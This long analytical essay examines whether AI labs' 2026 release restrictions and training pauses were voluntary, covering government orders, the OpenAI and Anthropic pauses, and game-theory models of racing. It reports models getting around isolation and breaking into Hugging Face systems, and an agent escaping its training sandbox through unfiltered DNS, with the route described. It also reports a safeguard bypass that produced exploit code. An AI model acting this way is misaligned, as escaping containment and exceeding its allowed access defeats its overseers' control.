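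Mayer Brown's lawyers considered the use of both powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

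The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

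It is unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the next day that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, according to *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a minor weakness. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it before its release, teiss reported. If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a request before it received the order, which gave other developers good reason to treat later requests as orders.

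Nobody has published a good estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost. If Fable 5 would have added 10% to sales of about $900 million a week, its 19 days offline cost about $240 million. The true figure could be much lower, because customers could return to older Claude models and Anthropic was short of chips. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that the company's published revenue rates are too far apart in time to isolate the effect.

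FutureSearch kept its forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 at $93 billion, but lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late that month from about 88% to 78%, because Anthropic would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product. Anthropic went public in November. Any loss from the order was not a costly signal, because Anthropic didn't choose it.

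### The terms of the return

On June 26, Lutnick let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke them, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. By Schelling's standards, these promises are stronger than the RSP was, because someone other than Anthropic can punish a breach. But they make Anthropic's later caution weaker evidence of its motives, since the company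 may be trying to avoid another order.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on June 26. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month but had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

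Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. But Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news", not as a sacrifice for safety, and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. He had told employees that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI also wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

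Altman was open about this, so outsiders have a good idea of what OpenAI would have done without the request. The 12 days of limited access are evidence that OpenAI was willing to cooperate with the government, or feared it, but not that it thought GPT-5.6 was too dangerous to sell.

The government had just taken Anthropic's models offline, months after trying to cut the company off for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Its request to OpenAI therefore carried a threat, even if nobody stated one. In the earlier example of the two labs, the indifferent lab releases on time because delaying would leave it $200 million worse off. Now suppose officials quietly ask both labs to delay, and each lab believes there is a one-in-four chance that refusing will bring an order costing it $1 billion.

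Complying avoids an expected loss of $250 million, so the indifferent lab is now $50 million better off delaying (250 − 200). Outsiders who don't know about the request will conclude that both labs are careful. If the chance of an order were 60%, the expected loss would be $600 million, more than the $500 million in lost sales, so the indifferent lab would delay even if everyone knew about the request and gave the lab no credit for delaying.

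### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. He regards the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Lawyers writing on Mondaq also thought that taking part might be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

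The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The administration responds that developers take part by choice and that the export controls addressed a specific danger. Lutnick said he withdrew the controls after his department evaluated the risk of the models being diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No published rule makes developers wait for approval, but a company planning a release also has to consider what may happen if it doesn't wait.

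Officials may have intervened more often than the public knows. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares its hidden reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, outsiders may have credited or blamed companies for the government's decisions.

### The cryptography findings

The same problem came up in December 2026 over research rather than a product. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects online banking and private messages. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did.

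*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. On December 8 the agency disputed such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

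The two companies published a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the US government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They said the public faced no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were not publishing their methods. They announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

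Both a careful lab and an indifferent one would probably have kept these findings secret without being asked. A careful lab would have done so because cryptographers often withhold details of an attack until people can replace the vulnerable system. An indifferent lab could hardly have sold the findings openly, and people would have blamed it if criminals used them. A request from the NSA would have given either lab another reason. The companies gave up scientific credit but probably almost no revenue.

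The lack of an announced pause is also hard to interpret. A lab might have continued the research because it thought the work made people safer, or because it didn't want to fall behind. It might also have paused without telling anyone. The companies acknowledged that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the two sides coordinated their statements that day. The public therefore has no independent account from either side.

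A company can claim credit for its principles if it acted freely, or for its cooperation if officials pressed it. In its June 30 post, Anthropic described giving the government early access to its models, and providing computing power for official tests, as a partnership that built on nearly two years of joint work. Lutnick's letter made keeping the controls off conditional on a similar promise to cooperate on future releases. Both descriptions can be accurate, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have offered if its best model had still been on sale. Officials also benefit from this uncertainty, because a secret request lets them influence a release without having to defend the decision in public.

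### Rules that bind everyone

Forcing companies to hold back may still be the better way to make AI safer. A company that holds back alone can lose its customers to competitors, and a rule that covers all of them removes most of that risk. A rule also restrains companies that don't care about safety. Someone who mainly wants fewer dangerous releases could reasonably accept knowing less about companies' motives.

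The June 12 order applied to one company and left its competitors free to sell, so it was not a rule of this kind. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators wrote that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. Even a rule for every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to compete.

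Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. On the day it lost its two best models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Its support for such a power is more persuasive than it would be if only competitors had suffered from it. But a company also gains if its rivals have to meet standards it already meets.

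A clear rule can make a company's motives easier to judge, but only if the rule is public. When people know the legal minimum, anything a company does beyond it is more likely to be its own choice, as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers was.

### Records that would help

Much of the evidence that would show whether a company's restraint was voluntary or compelled already exists, but companies and officials keep most of it private. The Commerce Department doesn't publish letters like the one it sent Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix its models voluntarily, and whether other developers had received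 similar letters. The senators later asked how the administration records its informal demands.

| Record | What outsiders could learn | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's release plan, dated before officials made a request | Whether it already meant to hold the model back | Altman's statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch |
| Dated requests and orders, with any penalties threatened | Whether the company could safely have refused | Partial accounts of the letters to Anthropic |
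| The government's framework and thresholds | What it expects of every developer | The executive order, but not the framework |
| Requests made to competitors with similar models | Whether the company did more than others in its position | Only scattered reports |

Officials could release much of this without helping anyone attack a computer. Where the details have to stay secret, a company could publish the number of government requests it receives each year to limit its models, as technology companies already do with secret demands for user data. It could also give its release plan to an outside auditor before showing a model to officials, and the auditor could later confirm whether the company had already planned the restriction. A company that expects a request could get around this check by adding the restriction to its plan in advance.

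## August to December 2026: pauses in training and release

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and presented them as their own decisions. Some affected the training of new models as well as the sale of finished ones. The two main stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. A company that stops either stage can keep selling the models it already has, so the cost of a pause depends on what the company stops.

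### OpenAI's August halt

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had weakened their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to, parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

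On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. The company was pausing some work and slowing the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On August 18, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

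OpenAI's framework can require it to stop developing a Critical model, so the August halt is some evidence that the framework constrained the company. But OpenAI stopped only part of its training and decided for itself when to resume. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause before anything tested it.

The slowdown also didn't keep Astra off the market for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, GPT-6 Astra was on sale and use was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

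### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's next pause stopped much more, though the incident that led to it was smaller. On September 20, an AI agent looking for information during a training run got out of its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, explains how. The agent used its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. But the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and the agent used this gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

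OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the API kept running. The pause lasted 11 days, until October 1. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one, which wasted some of the computing power it had already used.

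On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorized actions. This delay affected sales more directly than the training pause did, although customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

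OpenAI kept some restrictions after the pause ended. OpenAI's November paper *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures are installment costs, and they may matter more than the 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

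OpenAI has said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is plausible, but OpenAI was short of computing power that month. If it could use some of the idle training chips to serve customers, it lost less than it would have at another time.

### What Anthropic stopped

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. As Ball (2026) summarizes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down because AI was now helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He still thought that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents.

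He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The measures included a six-week pause in pretraining and a separate pause on releases with no fixed end. Some news coverage confused the two. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

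| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Other training and all sales | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities |
| OpenAI, September 25 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | ChatGPT and the API | An agent reached the internet |
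| Anthropic, November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and all sales | Better security and alignment, with no incident |
| Anthropic, November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Sales of existing models | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Research with older models | A first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

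Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Amodei said the company could extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Many came from the teams that build its models. Outsiders can't easily count these people or tell whether they return to their old teams. But if the transfers last, they may slow Anthropic more than a six-week delay would, because skilled researchers are scarce and the transfers have no end date.

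### Pausing with and without an incident

A pause after an incident is usually weaker evidence of a company's motives, because even a company indifferent to safety would want to fix a sandbox that its models could escape from. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, stricter laws and angry customers. In September OpenAI was facing resignations, warnings from former researchers and a White House meeting about AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that labs might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

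OpenAI still did more than the incident required. It said the September escape was less serious than the earlier ones and was caught by its monitoring within minutes. It could have fixed the DNS filter and continued. Instead, it stopped most work on its best models for 11 days and told the public why. This suggests that it either was worried about safety or thought another failure would be very expensive.

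Anthropic's November delay looks more voluntary. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had left badly configured test environments and reached real systems. According to 北京商报, it responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments and pausing nonessential training.

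Anthropic was under other pressures too. Days before its shares began trading on November 19, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices the day trading began. A new Congress was about to take office after an election in which many voters had turned against AI. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked the new Congress for legislation, so the delay also made his proposals more persuasive.

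A company that pauses without an incident can also choose a convenient time. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and could use the six weeks and the chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that same month, so it had a new model to sell during the pause. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

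Anthropic's outside evaluators could help settle this. The company has given employee-like access to METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and to the consulting firm Accenture. If their access covers training schedules, they could check when Anthropic originally planned to start the run and what it did with the chips during the delay.

### How much the six weeks delay

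METR reported on November 20 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's limit is the length at which it succeeds half the time. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 0.4 of a doubling, so a complete six-week stop would reduce a model's limit from, for example, 35 hours to about 27.

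The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much smaller figure. In its model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is 2 to 3 days, or 0.02 to 0.03 of a doubling, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On this estimate, each week that Anthropic waits to start pretraining delays those capabilities by half a day or less.

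The two figures differ mainly because the first assumes that all progress stops, while the second assumes that research and development continue. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still test new training methods on small models and improve the company's existing models. They can apply what they learn to the large run that starts in January, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. METR's trend also depends on the best models from across the industry, and Anthropic's competitors have not stopped.

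Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. The group predicts that keeping to the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay happens only once, but the 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, so it repeatedly slows the process by which one model helps build the next.

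Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, the group's model predicts delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. All these forecasts are very uncertain, partly because nobody has seen AI automate its own development. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, so it could end the practice after one or two models.

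### Whether six weeks is a large sacrifice

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest competitor, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Amodei also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is about 12 to 23% of that lead.

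This comparison measures something different from the AI Futures estimate. Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from its next model even if dangerous AI were delayed by only three days. Its revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would raise sales by 10%, a full six-week launch delay would cost Anthropic about $800 million in revenue. But Anthropic would recover some of that if research during the delay made the model better or its training faster.

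Anthropic's competitors had also slowed down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, although they stopped different things. Anthropic therefore probably gave up less of its lead in November than it would have by pausing in July.

Investors don't seem to have considered the delay expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the $1.5 trillion valuation implied by its share sale, that is about $105 billion, far more than the company could plausibly have lost in sales. The shares were volatile that month, and some investors may have been reacting to Amodei's other proposals or to denials of an incident. A single day's movement is weak evidence, but shareholders would be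 unlikely to bid up the price if they believed the company had made a large sacrifice. Amodei and many employees own shares, so even a company indifferent to safety would have had reason to announce the same delay if it expected this reaction.

Some safety advocates think the delay is too small for another reason. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

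Amodei thinks that stopping altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring large benefits. He believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who agrees with him about the risks can see six weeks of work on security and alignment as a useful precaution, while someone who agrees with Lifland will see it as a tiny part of the time needed, even if Anthropic was sincere in giving up that time.

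They also disagree about how a law should slow AI down. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds until their safeguards improve, because companies would then have a reason to build better safeguards. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough, but a limit on computing power would also restrict companies that had taken every precaution.

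Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei calls it a race to the top, in which Anthropic competes at the frontier and shows that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a new employee tells him that a safety practice attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

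Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but thinks it does too much harm, because Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build more capable models faster. He notes that Amodei says the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall behind for a while and still influence its rivals. Amodei answers that a leader has more influence. The six weeks therefore test his strategy only slightly, since Anthropic could accept them without expecting to fall behind.

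### Whether one company's restraint can slow a race

A company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. But in a 2026 model from the University of Chicago, a credible promise to go slower can benefit the company that makes it. A hypothetical race between two labs shows one way this can happen.

Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth $100 billion, and each chooses whether to go fast or slow. An AI disaster would destroy the prize for both. The chance of disaster is 40% if both go fast, 30% if only one does and 10% if neither does. The leading lab is more likely to win if both go at the same speed, but the other can catch up if it alone goes fast.

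| Leader | Follower | Leader's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Leader's expected prize | Follower's expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 60% | $36bn | $24bn |
| Fast | Slow | 85% | $59.5bn | $10.5bn |
| Slow | Fast | 50% | $35bn | $35bn |
| Slow | Slow | 60% | $54bn | $36bn |

Without a promise, the leader does better by going fast whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and also goes fast, because it can expect $24 billion by going fast and only $10.5 billion by going slow. The leader can then expect $36 billion. If the leader could bind itself to go slow, the follower would slow down too, because it could expect $36 billion by going slow and $35 billion by going fast. The leader could then expect $54 billion, so binding itself would gain it $18 billion.

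The follower will ignore a promise to slow down that the leader can easily break. It can work out that, once it has slowed down, the leader could raise its own expected prize from $54 billion to $59.5 billion by speeding up again.

The result also depends on how much the follower can gain by racing. If the follower had a 60% chance of winning by going fast while the leader went slow, it could expect $42 billion, so it would race. The leader could then expect $28 billion, less than if it had promised nothing. The example also assumes that there are only two labs, that they share the same estimates of danger, and that the follower can see how fast the leader is going. With several competitors, a single one that cares little about disaster may keep the others racing.

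Anthropic's delay gives rivals little reason to slow down, because they may expect the company to return to full speed. It can resume pretraining in January, and Amodei has not promised to stay slower than his competitors. The evaluators could make a longer promise more believable by confirming that Anthropic was keeping it, but they could not stop the company from changing its mind.

Rivals may also doubt the danger itself. A model presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) describes races in which competitors suspect a developer of exaggerating its warnings. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that persuades its rivals to slow down gets more time to overtake them.

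Suppose that a new kind of model is dangerous half the time. Half of all labs are honest and warn only when they find danger, while the other half always warn, to slow their rivals down. A rival that hears a warning should be only two-thirds confident that the danger is real. If it would slow down only when it was at least 75% sure, it would ignore even an honest lab's warning. But if every lab that issued a warning also had to stop its own training, and would lose more by stopping than it could gain from a false warning, only labs that had found danger would warn, and their rivals could believe them.

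This illustration assumes that rivals can see that the dishonest lab has really stopped, and that the lab gains nothing else from stopping. A false warning could become profitable again if the lab's share price rose or if the pause fell between training runs.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of danger than Anthropic's delay, though weaker evidence of good motives. The July break-in affected an outside company, which could confirm that something had happened. OpenAI also published the sequence of events in September, and competitors could check whether their own sandboxes had the same weakness. Anthropic's competitors can agree that better security is sensible without learning anything new about how dangerous its next model would be.

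### The legal risk of slowing down together

If rivals slowed down together, each would lose much less than by acting alone. Altman told employees in September that he was considering whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. In October OpenAI called for collective action by the leading labs, combined with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another. By December it was proposing shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, and the first check would be of how well people could monitor a model. OpenAI left open where to set that threshold and how a developer would pass.

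American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less choice or pay more. A safety pause has a different purpose, but it can have the same effect on customers, who wait longer for better models.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Companies don't break the law merely by making the same decision independently, so the subscribers would normally have to show an agreement. Public statements can be part of the evidence of one, especially if one executive offers to slow down on condition that others do and the others then respond.

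This is a problem for conditional promises, including the one in version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to match competitors' safeguards under certain conditions. Such a promise works only if companies tell each other what they will do and prove that they are doing it. The more clearly they do so, the more their conduct may look like an agreement. A company that acts alone avoids that risk, but it bears the full competitive disadvantage and will probably choose a shorter pause.

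The lawsuit also makes companies' explanations harder to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have a legal reason to describe each pause as an independent decision, whether or not they expected the other to respond. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which technical details they may share and whether they may agree on a date to stop training, but such guidance would not necessarily prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

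## October and November 2026: the record disputed, and put to investors

Companies usually defend these decisions one at a time, but in October 2026 Anthropic had to defend its whole record, first to a critic and then to prospective investors.

The dispute began after Anthropic sent a few congressional offices a draft of the federal AI safety law it wanted, and someone leaked a version to the press. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model, but federal rules would replace significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the main criticisms and said the company would revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government needs to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in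 court. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

According to Constantin, Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things that made it look like any other company racing to win. Amodei answered on October 21. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list and summarizes Amodei's response.

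| Calvin's nine points | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip design team, $500 billion in computing deals and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | These four are ordinary business and came before his September call to slow down |
| It dropped its promise to pause, and it wrote a weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
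| It played down Claude's break-ins in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these three better, and he takes responsibility |

The four points about chips and research are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A company indifferent to safety would buy as much computing power as it could, but so would a careful company that believed it had to lead the industry to influence it. Amodei said that much of what Calvin criticized followed from this strategy, the race to the top. Calvin's other points are stronger evidence, because they concern what Anthropic did when its promises or public positions became inconvenient.

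### Amodei's nine costly acts

Amodei also listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that, he said, had cost it commercially while making AI safer. He thought they far outweighed Calvin's nine.

| Kind of cost | What Anthropic did | Did it restrain revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue refused | Stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies | Yes |
| Revenue refused | Rejected the Pentagon's terms | Yes |
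| Revenue refused | Put strict biology filters on its models | Yes, by turning away some users |
| Lead given up | Kept its Mythos-class models from general release until June | Yes, for a time |
| Political risk | Supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and other state laws | No |
| Political risk | Published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on the federal rules it wanted | No |
| Political risk | Supported export controls on China | No |
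| Work and exposure | Published long reports on its models and their risks | No |
| Money given away | Put about 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund | No |

Only four of the nine restrained Anthropic's own sales, though the others may still have hurt the company. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported SB 53 when doing so was "politically perilous", and had argued for a stronger bill than the one California passed. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the endorsement displeased the White House. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it played up dangers to win support for rules it was well placed to follow.

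Sacks had a point about the direct cost of SB 53. Since 2023, Anthropic had been publishing the kind of safety framework that the law requires, so the law required more change from companies that had not. But a company interested only in burdening its rivals would have had to weigh that small advantage against angering an administration that bought its products and controlled its exports. Anthropic's support for state laws is therefore some evidence of conviction, though it shows a willingness to take political risks rather than to give up sales.

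The draft bill makes this item harder to interpret, because Anthropic had supported state laws at some risk and then proposed a federal law that would override parts of them. Cimino said that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft took its risk thresholds from California law. Mowshowitz didn't think the draft's standard was strong enough to justify the override.

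### Whether other motives explain the list

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. He replied by pointing to the record as a whole, which he said he was proud of. It is reasonable to argue that if a skeptic needs a different explanation for every sacrifice, those explanations become harder to believe as the list gets longer.

The argument depends on whether the excuses really are different. Suppose an outsider initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be careful or indifferent. Suppose also that a careful company would certainly take all four actions that restrained revenue, while an indifferent one would have a 50% chance of finding a selfish reason for each. If those reasons were unrelated, an indifferent company would take all four actions only one time in 16, and the outsider should be about 94% confident that Anthropic is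 careful. But a single motive, such as wanting a trusted brand, might lead an indifferent company to take all four. If there were a 50% chance that it had that motive, the outsider should be only 67% confident.

The real cases lie in between. Fear of copying helps explain the ban on Chinese-owned customers, a shortage of chips helps explain the wait for Mythos, and fear of lawsuits helps explain the biology filters. None of these explains the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but a reputation for responsibility is useful in all four cases. Amodei and Calvin also each chose which acts to list, and neither counted the times Anthropic could have made a sacrifice and decided not to.

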